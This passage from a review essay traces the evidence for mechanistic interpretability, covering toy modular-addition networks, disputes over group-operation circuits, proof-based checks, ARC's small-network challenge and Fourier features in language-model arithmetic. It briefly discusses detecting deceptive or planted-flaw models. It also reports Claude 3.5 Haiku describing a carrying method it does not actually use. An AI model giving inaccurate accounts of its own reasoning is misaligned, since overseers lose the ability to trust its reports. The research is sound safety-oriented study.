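Nanda began with an objection he considered legitimate, that the field cherry-picks. Its best-known successes were induction heads, a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 Small that handles indirect objects, and his own addition network. All three involve neat, algorithmic tasks. Nanda accepted that the evidence was entirely consistent with researchers doing well on everything below some threshold of difficulty and failing completely on everything above it. He called this possibility very hard to falsify, and later in the same answer said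 it was "completely plausible that the field is just doomed".

His hope came from a series of surprises. He first thought of networks as an inscrutable mess of linear algebra. Then Olah and colleagues interpreted neurons in an image model, found circuits, and later wrote curve detectors by hand and swapped them in. At each stage he expected the success to end, thinking the approach would not scale, would not transfer to language, or would have to start afresh with every new model. But researchers made progress on transformers too, and induction heads, which he and his colleagues first found in two-layer toy models, were present in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

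The addition network is not in this series, and Nanda mentioned it in this part of the interview only as an example of the neat problems that critics accuse the field of picking. Induction heads did more for his confidence because researchers had found them in a different toy model and then looked for them in much larger models. Earlier in the interview, he called this the main data anyone had on whether findings from small models carry over to big ones.

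Even so, he did not think that people could fully reverse-engineer a frontier model by hand. He joked that if researchers could work out each of GPT-3's neurons in a day, having millions left to do would be a nice problem to have. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons in its MLP layers, so at that rate one person would need nearly 13,000 years. His hope of fully understanding a model such as GPT-5, which did not yet exist, depended largely on AI systems doing most of the reverse-engineering. These systems would be more capable than those of early 2023, though perhaps still short of human level. He called this an ambitious goal that the field was nowhere near. For now, he wanted at least 20 well-understood circuits in real language models, up from the three the field had.

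He also thought partial success would be worth having. If a large team could spend two years on a single system and find out whether it was misaligned, he would call that reasonably useful. It would be better to tell within a day whether a system was deceptive, and better still to have an automated check that other alignment researchers could run on their own methods. None of these requires explaining every neuron. It might be enough to recognise the specific circuits involved in deception, which he thought could be a much easier problem.

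### The addition network as a demonstration

In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) spent the first half trying to convince the audience that mechanistic understanding was at least possible. His example was the modular addition network, whose algorithm fits on one slide. He concluded only that understanding is possible "at least in some contexts".

He then pointed out that this was a safety workshop and spent the rest of the talk on sparse autoencoders, which his team was working on and which researchers had already applied to GPT-4 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. So he used the toy model to answer people who thought that understanding a network was impossible in principle, and results from large models to argue that the research might matter for safety.

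Afterwards, one person asked Nanda whether he had ever tried to falsify the idea that the structure of neural networks is understandable. Nanda replied that it was hard to see how, because when researchers fail to interpret something, they can't easily tell whether the network is uninterpretable or they just aren't good enough yet. Failures therefore hardly count against the hypothesis, even though successes count in its favour.

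Another questioner said that even fully understood circuits often looked messy, and asked whether a person could reason about a frontier model once it was fully understood. Nanda said that neither outcome would massively surprise him. He expected large models to contain a huge number of rules of thumb that happen to correlate with the right answer, so explaining 99.9% of a model's performance would mean dealing with a long tail of them. He thought the broad strokes might still make sense. When someone asked why deception would be in the broad strokes and not in the tail, he answered that a model probably has more circuitry for whatever matters most, and that pursuing goals would matter a great deal. He said nobody had tested this.

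### Proofs and extracted programs

Nanda also told the workshop that he was pretty sceptical of people who wanted interpretability to provide guarantees as strong as those of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did want such guarantees. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) argued that the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence was to build it to provably meet human-specified requirements. They thought this would soon be technically feasible, with advanced AI doing much of the work.

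In outline, a neural network learns to do a task, and automated mechanistic interpretability then extracts what it has learnt and turns it into ordinary code. An AI system looks for a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

The addition network resembles the first half of this scheme, because training found an algorithm and people extracted it in a form they could write down. The scheme also avoids one problem with the explanation of that network. If the extracted code runs in place of the network, it has to meet the specification but doesn't have to match everything the network did. However, addition is not a useful guide to writing the specification. The requirement for addition modulo 113 fits on one line, and a computer can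 check every case. No one has an equally precise statement of what it means for a general-purpose model never to manipulate its users.

Tegmark was also part of a group that tried to automate the extraction step. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Lad and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a set of numbers from each step to the next. They simplified the trained networks and tried to rewrite these numbers as whole numbers or bits. When this worked, they could describe the network as a table of states and transitions. They then searched for short formulas that reproduced the table and wrote them as Python code. For example, from a network that had learnt to add binary numbers, the method recovered the schoolbook procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying.

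They tested the method on 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. When they asked GPT-4 to write programs for the same tasks, it solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, and neither solved 19.

This result is stronger than one solved network because no person had to spend weeks looking at weights and because it includes a failure rate. From a single hand-analysed success, we cannot tell how many similar networks the same researcher would have failed to solve. Here, the method failed nearly half the time, on tasks chosen because small networks can learn them. It also depends on the network's internal state reducing to a few discrete values, which suits adding binary digits much better than most of what a language model does.

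### Olah's dreams and Amodei's deadline

The most prominent statements of hope came from Anthropic. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023, Olah (2023) described what he wanted to build once researchers had solved superposition. He ultimately wanted to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people, even in situations unlike any in its training. Testing can't establish this because it only covers the situations someone thought to test. Olah suggested that if researchers had a complete list of a model's features, they might be able to go through all of them and so talk about everything the model might do. He called this idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

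Much of the note gives reasons to expect order among the many millions of features, because a list that long would be useless without it. In image models, features often come in families, such as the curve detectors, and the weights between them follow the same regular pattern. Olah regarded this as one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models, since people can understand a huge database if its entries follow a pattern. He also cited experiments in which related neurons gathered in the same branch of a network. He had much less evidence for language models, because superposition hid any structure they had. Some neurons seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language, which could be a simple family. Induction heads showed that a small circuit could have a large effect, because a visible bump appears in a language model's training curve when they form.

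He builds his case for scaling up from these examples, nearly all from models that do real tasks. That fits with his 2022 note on the analogy with software, where he set toy networks aside.

Two years later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to an MRI scan for AI, a check-up likely to find problems including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round safeguards. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

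Amodei's 2027 goal is to detect most problems, while his longer forecast is about detecting them in a sophisticated and reliable way in much more capable systems. It is hard to judge whether the 2027 goal has been met, because he attached no number to "most" and didn't list the problems. Neither commitment amounts to ambitious reverse-engineering, because problems can be detected without explaining everything a model does, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what every cell is doing.

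Amodei was fairly explicit about what had persuaded him. His history of the field, which doesn't mention modular addition, starts with neurons for cars and wheels in image models, then moves to the simple copying mechanisms that Anthropic found in language models in 2021. Next came superposition, which blocked progress until sparse autoencoders offered a way round it. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so that would be about 3% at most. More recent results made him feel the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Researchers had traced how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and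 several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

### How much of the optimism came from modular addition

The result cannot have caused all of the optimism, because some of it came earlier. In 2020, two years before anyone explained the addition network, Olah and colleagues claimed that features and circuits could be "rigorously studied and understood". Their evidence came from an image model that does a real task.

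Quintin Pope made an even bolder argument in his December 2021 essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, drawing mainly on neuroscience. He asked readers to imagine studying alien AI systems under terrible conditions. Each system is unique, nobody can pause it, copy it or run it again on a different input, and the only instruments are a handful of electrodes, each much bigger than the circuits it is supposed to measure. James Olds and Peter Milner worked under roughly these conditions in 1953, yet they discovered that running a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Brains did not evolve to be understandable, Pope argued, so people who deliberately design networks to be understandable should be able to do much better.

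The essay uses "interpretable" in two senses: understanding a system's algorithms, and predictably changing its behaviour by intervening on its internal states. The brain-stimulation experiments are evidence for the second. Olds and Milner could influence a rat's behaviour without knowing how its brain computed anything, so their success doesn't show that someone could write down the algorithm. Pope was also mainly predicting that people could build more interpretable systems, rather than that they could reverse-engineer the ones companies already have.

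Even so, the essay changed at least one person's mind. A commenter who had spent a few months in late 2021 and early 2022 comparing approaches to alignment wrote that Pope's comparison with neuroscience, an argument about rats, had convinced them of the potential of interpretability research more than anything else they had come across in that time. This is unusually direct evidence of influence because the commenter identified the argument, the change of mind and the period.

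Most references to the addition network give less direct evidence of its influence. Researchers may cite a result because it changed their minds, because it is the clearest example of something they already believed, or because a paper's introduction needs a reference on the subject. By his own account, image circuits and induction heads had already won Nanda over, but in his 2024 talk he used modular addition to convince the audience that understanding a network is at least possible. Using the example this way isn't dishonest, and it might well have persuaded a newcomer in the audience, who might then have formed a view of the whole field from its tidiest case.

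Public statements also don't fully show what people find convincing. Amodei was writing partly to recruit researchers and to argue for government policy, and results from his own company's commercial models suited those purposes better than a network that adds two numbers. Olah was explaining his team's research plans. Either may have been encouraged by the addition result without thinking it worth discussing. But both explained at some length why they were hopeful, and the reasons they gave don't depend on that result.

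The evidence that the result influenced people is strongest for those who were newer to the field or were choosing what to work on. Nanda's mentee said he joined the field because of it, and several groups of researchers went on to study the same kind of network. Nanda also reported that people got excited about doing more interpretability on algorithmic tasks, the part of its influence he most wanted to discourage. While the paper was still under review, he told Filan that his own interests had already mostly shifted away from grokking and from models so far removed from language models.

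## Later checks on the solved small networks

Nanda thought there was little left to learn from interpretability research on small algorithmic tasks, but several groups continued the work. Some trained similar networks, or reanalysed the same kind, and checked whether they used the same algorithm. Others tried to turn an explanation into a proof about a network's accuracy, which is hard to do if the explanation leaves out something important. Their results are the best evidence for judging earlier claims that the explanations were complete.

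### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention they fixed to give every position the same weight. Both learnt the task and placed the numbers on circles, as the network for modulus 113 had. The ordinary transformer then used the Clock, adding the two angles. The one with fixed attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza.

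The two methods differ in how they compute 8 + 6 = 2 on an ordinary clock face. The Clock turns the hand by the angle for 8 and then by the angle for 6, which leaves it at 2. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 1, directly opposite 7. Doubling 1 also gives 2. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

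This suits a simple network because it avoids multiplying one input by another. Averaging requires only a weighted sum, and doubling the angle requires only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza has a weakness, though. On the clock face, 4 + 10 = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, so the Pizza can't tell them apart. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* show the same thing:

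Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks all the scores when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on a circle. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is under 0.03 for the closest pairs. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the Clock network needed only three to reach 100%.

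Two other tests gave more evidence that the two networks worked differently. The Pizza method averages the positions of *a* and *b*, which treats them alike, so a small change to either position should affect the logits in the same way. The average similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the ordinary transformer, where 1 is a perfect match. The second test compared the fixed-attention network's logits with both formulas, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

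The wrong formula still explained three quarters of the variance, more than the 64% that a sum of cosines explained in one of the networks that Nanda and colleagues had counted as using Fourier multiplication. The figures come from different tests, and they don't show that that network used another algorithm. But a formula can evidently fit fairly well just because it resembles the right one.

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying how strongly attention depended on the input, from not at all to the normal amount. In networks of width 128, those with little attention learnt the Pizza and those with more learnt the Clock, with a sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more attention before they learnt the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Near the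 boundary, a network may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

These findings don't contradict the account of the original network, which had ordinary attention and a width of 128, but they suggest that it was less typical than it seemed. The Clock and the Pizza together cover only networks whose lookup tables form nearly perfect circles. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, these were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Their criterion was strict, so some of the other networks may have narrowly missed it, but some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. They left those networks for future work.

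### A dispute about shuffles

The Clock and the Pizza were different algorithms learnt by different networks, whereas a dispute over a related task was about networks of the same kind, trained in the same way.

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members into a third (the rule must also meet a few conditions). Another example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five objects, since doing one shuffle after another amounts to a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups.

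Their algorithm represents each member of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two members. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer *c* and adds up the diagonal. This total is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the final matrix is then the identity, which leaves everything where it is. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the original algorithm is a special case.

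Chughtai and colleagues tested this mainly on a small MLP that had learnt to combine shuffles of five objects. They had the same kind of evidence as for modular addition, and it looked about as good. Two of the standard matrix representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits. Keeping only that part of the logits cut the loss by 70%, and removing the rest of the logits made no difference.

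Chughtai and colleagues investigated whether different networks learn the same thing. They distinguished strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share general principles but each applies them in a partly arbitrary way. They found only the weak kind. Every network seemed to use the algorithm they had proposed, but which representations it used, and how many, varied with the random starting weights. They still claimed that they could completely characterise the family of circuits that networks learn on these tasks.

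In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network but argued that it used cosets instead of multiplying matrices. A coset is, roughly, a set of group members that are alike in some respect. For example, the 120 shuffles divide into five sets of 24 according to where they send the first object. If a network can work out which set contains the answer, for several ways of dividing the shuffles, it can pick the one shuffle that belongs to all of those sets.

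Both teams had full access to the weights, could check every input and knew the mathematics of the task, but they still disagreed about what the networks were doing. Only a stricter test than either team had used settled the disagreement.

### From explanation to guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a test of whether someone understands a network in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It assumes that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

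The task, Max-of-*K*, is to output the largest of *K* input numbers. In the main experiment, *K* was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving about 16.8 million possible inputs. The 151 trained transformers each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. They use a simple algorithm in which the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

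To turn this into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate a minimum accuracy. Each program uses the explanation to treat large batches of inputs together. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the program assumes the most damaging behaviour the weights allow. It then counts the inputs on which the network would still give the right answer. A separate proof that holds for any weights shows that the calculated minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one.

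This is much harsher than an ordinary ablation because it measures how well the network would do if the unexplained parts reduced its performance as much as possible on every input.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Four of them show the pattern (the number of operations stands for the length of the proof):

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
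| Treat attention, copying and the direct route separately | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-route matrices | 2<sup>21</sup> | 61.0% |

The second strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses them to put a limit on all the others. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using more of the explanation shortened the proof further but brought the guarantee down to 70% or less. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the whole drop comes from what the explanation doesn't account for.

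In the matrix that controls attention, the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, so the part left unexplained looks minor. But small errors in different parts of a network might reinforce each other, and anyone writing a proof without knowing how they combine has to assume that they do. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and see them as a key obstacle to the method. The obstacle is likely to grow in deeper networks, which have more places for errors to build up. Four numbers was also the longest input for which the team could feasibly check every case.

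Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to the dispute about shuffles and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The networks contained the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had described, but these matrices acted on small sets of vectors by rearranging them. For shuffles of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle of the objects also shuffles the vectors. Knowing where one vector ends up is equivalent to knowing which coset the shuffle belongs to, so the coset account was also partly right.

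In the new explanation, the network has neurons for each pair of vectors in a set. Applying a candidate answer *c* and then undoing both input shuffles would leave every vector where it started if *c* were right, but would move some of them if it were wrong. The neurons for the pairs involved would then lower the score of *c*.

From this explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of their networks were at least 95% accurate, about three times faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Using only the earlier explanations, they couldn't prove anything useful about accuracy. This is good evidence that neither earlier explanation was complete, but it doesn't show that either was false. A true explanation can be too vague to support a proof, and Wu and colleagues translated the earlier explanations into proofs themselves while proposing their own. The new explanation may also be incomplete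 for the other 55% of the networks, where the proven minimum accuracy was lower. Those networks might work differently, or the proof might underestimate their accuracy.

### How the MLP layer multiplies

The original account of modular addition didn't explain how ReLU neurons perform multiplication. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips. Each neuron in the layer supplies one strip.

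A short calculation shows how this can work for the Pizza. Take a neuron that measures how far the midpoint of *a* and *b* lies in some direction *φ*, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and passes it on to each answer *c* with weight cos(*wc* − 2*φ*). If there are neurons for every direction, their total contribution is

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 − *φ*)) cos(*wc* − 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

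with *φ* running once round the circle. Apart from the ⅔, this is exactly the Pizza score. No single neuron multiplies anything or doubles an angle, but the sum over all of them does. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral, but it doesn't need many. With 44 evenly spaced neurons, the error is at most about half a per cent of the maximum score.

This replaces a list of separate neurons with one formula, which makes proofs shorter. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues could bound the network's error in time proportional to the network's size. Filling this gap took about two years from the first post on the addition network, which is probably the most closely studied small network in the field.

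### One abstract algorithm

By 2025, papers on modular addition alone had described Clocks, Pizzas and networks that used every available frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are all versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 can't be factored this way, but a network can do something similar. At each frequency, a neuron responds to numbers on one stretch of the circle, so it shows roughly where on that circle the answer lies. As in the original network, a few frequencies together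 single out one answer.

McCracken and colleagues also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a network. For a modulus of 113, four give at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by more than 0.4, where each frequency contributes at most 1 to a score. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. This sufficient number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies in the networks they trained grew the same way over a wide range of moduli.

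They also tested the idea on individual neurons in MLPs and in Clock and Pizza transformers, with one to four layers. They fitted simple waves to each neuron's input and checked whether the network still answered correctly when the fitted waves replaced the real values. In the first layer, simple waves fitted very well in every kind of network, and the replacement usually preserved accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that match its factors, as one would expect from the exact theorem.

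This is the broadest evidence so far that small networks have something in common when they learn to add, which is encouraging for researchers who hope to carry findings from one network to another. But the description is so general partly because it leaves out what distinguishes the networks. The Clock and the Pizza fail on different inputs when they have only one circle, and someone who knew only the abstract algorithm couldn't predict which pairs of numbers a given network would tend to get wrong.

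A one-layer MLP that receives each number as a bare symbol learns all the available frequencies, about half the modulus. With a lookup table or another layer, the network learns only a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also can't say how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, which they think researchers need to know to understand the task fully.

### When several explanations fit

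The dispute about shuffles raises the possibility that some networks don't have one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated explanations of very small networks and found that many of the explanations fitted equally well.

Suppose, for example, that a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether only the left one is on or only the right one is. Both procedures give the same output in all four cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. That would work if each neuron carried out one recognisable step, but if the neurons do a bit of each procedure, both descriptions may fit them about equally well.

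How much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. If all the surviving explanations predict the same behavior on new inputs, someone worried about safety can use any of them. The danger is that they differ on an input nobody has tried, and researchers studying a language model would rarely have a list of the alternatives to compare.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks intended as a challenge to the ambitious programme. They are transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put serious effort into the next one, which has 432 weights, but did not succeed in understanding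 it. The addition network is about 500 times larger than the 432-weight network, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain.

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running it on examples. ARC's practical test compares the estimate with one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing, and the estimate passes if it is at least as accurate. A stricter test, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. For example, relying on a weight being positive when it could just as well have been negative adds one bit. An explanation is complete when its total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the network.

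The smallest example takes two numbers as input, has 10 weights and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC divided the inputs into six regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula. The network is always right in four of them, and in the other two it compares two quantities whose coefficients match to about one part in 2,000. This mismatch accounts for the observed error rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-matches. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about that much selection, so it counts the network as fully understood.

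The network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, but it is less sure that it fully understands this network.

The network with 432 weights takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC could explain some of its 16 neurons well. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compare the latest number with the largest of the rest, leaving out one position. Someone designing such a network might choose these same features, and ARC used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have connections that are too dense to interpret this way. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network, or work out how the errors in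 its approximations add up.

ARC counts this explanation as incomplete by its own standard, because it doesn't give a good estimate of how often the network is right. It would pass as a success by looser standards, since it includes readable features, a plausible algorithm and a working copy built from the explanation, the kind of evidence that made the curve-detecting circuit so convincing. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough.

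At least two people have since tried to explain this network. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a linear formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Martin Keane sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons", and noticed that knowing which neurons are switched off at each step makes the whole calculation linear and much easier to analyse. Keane wasn't sure that this met the challenge. ARC replied to an earlier version that the argument seemed to be getting close, but still had to derive the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour.

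ARC's own progress has come from a different approach. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their estimates of the average output were better than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was even greater for rare events, which matters for safety because sampling is unlikely to turn up a failure that happens once in a billion runs. But these networks had random weights and were untrained, so they lacked the learned structure that made the 432-weight network hard. The method also doesn't produce a human-readable explanation, and ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

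### Self-correction or overconfidence

These checks can be seen as science working normally. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm within a year of the first post about the addition network, using similar tools. Later explanations mostly kept what was right in earlier ones. The Pizza algorithm still involves rotations, and the account that replaced the matrix and coset explanations has a place for both. The description of the original network has held up, and Yip and colleagues filled in a part it had left open. The field also has better tests than it had in 2023, since a proof can expose gaps that an ablation misses. Few areas of machine learning have rechecked their best-known results so carefully.

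The later checks can also be read as a reason for less optimism. Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their account, including ablations that matched their predictions, but it was still incomplete. It took other teams to show this, even though the task has only 14,400 possible inputs and textbooks fully cover its mathematics. Most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained remain unexplained. ARC, which wants complete explanations, couldn't produce one for a network with 432 weights.

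These readings are compatible, but they bear on different questions. The first gives a reason to expect that researchers will eventually explain small networks correctly. For safety, how far to trust a new explanation usually matters more, and the record there is worse. The original account of addition was right about its own network but less reliable as a guide to others, and the first general account of group operations missed structure in the networks it described. Someone deciding whether to release a frontier model would probably have only a first explanation, and no way to check it on every input.

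## Whether large language models do arithmetic the same way

Language models can learn to add numbers just by learning to predict text. Since 2024, several groups have studied their internals to find out how they add. Many of these researchers looked for signs of the algorithm found in the modular addition network, so their work is the most direct test of whether that result carries over to larger models.

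The toy-model results could carry over to large language models in three ways. Language models might use the same representation, with numbers at angles around circles. They might use the same algorithm, which adds the angles. And researchers might be able to explain them as completely, with formulas that can replace parts of the model and still give the right answers. Finding circles in a language model shows only that the representation is the same, because the Clock and Pizza networks both had circles but combined the numbers differently.

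It wasn't obvious that large language models would use even the circles found in toy models, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round and a model could place numbers along a line. Circles could still help with the last digit, which repeats every ten numbers, and a model that learns from decimal text has to get last digits right.

### Circles in language models

The evidence for a shared representation is strong. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions like "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. When they applied the Fourier transform to the model's lookup table for numbers, a few waves stood out, repeating about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. Similar waves stood out in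 the tables of other pretrained models.

The frequencies in the modular addition network depended on the random starting weights, whereas the periods in language models match the way people write numbers. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with period 10 tracks the last digit.

These waves came from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it developed no waves and reached only 94.44% accuracy, with many answers off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it a fixed, pretrained lookup table. This is a reason for caution about toy models, because training only on the task produced a different representation from the one in the pretrained model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), by several of the same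 researchers, reports that models trained from scratch on addition can also develop waves, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a fuller description of how language models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activations for a number *a* with the formula

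helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The list has nine entries: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, fitted to the model, turns these into activations. With only one period, the formula would describe a spiral staircase. On a staircase with period 10, 37 is directly above 27, so a number's direction from the central axis gives its last digit and its height gives its size.

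To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations at that number with those the helix predicts for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

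### How the models combine the numbers

GPT-2-XL forms its answer to an arithmetic problem gradually. Zhou and colleagues converted the activations at each of the model's 48 layers into a provisional answer, and found that between layers 20 and 30 it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Some layers favoured every number near the right answer, while others favoured every number that left the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. If the answer was 108, for example, a layer might favour all the even numbers.

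To separate these contributions, they removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the output of different layers. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The intact model scored 99.7%.

| Layers changed | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. It was off by less than 6 when the attention layers lacked short waves.

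*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum. A parallel path works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, because only one number of about the right size ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learnt that description from human-written text, and the description is no evidence of how the model adds internally.

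Zhou and colleagues also suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rely on waves. They couldn't examine these models' weights, so they based this on the models' wrong answers, most of which were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence, because a model that used the school method and failed to carry would make the same mistake.

None of this yet shows that the models use the Clock algorithm, because it doesn't explain how a layer gets the last digit of a sum from two separate numbers. A model could do that by rotation or by memorising the answer for each of the hundred possible pairs of digits.

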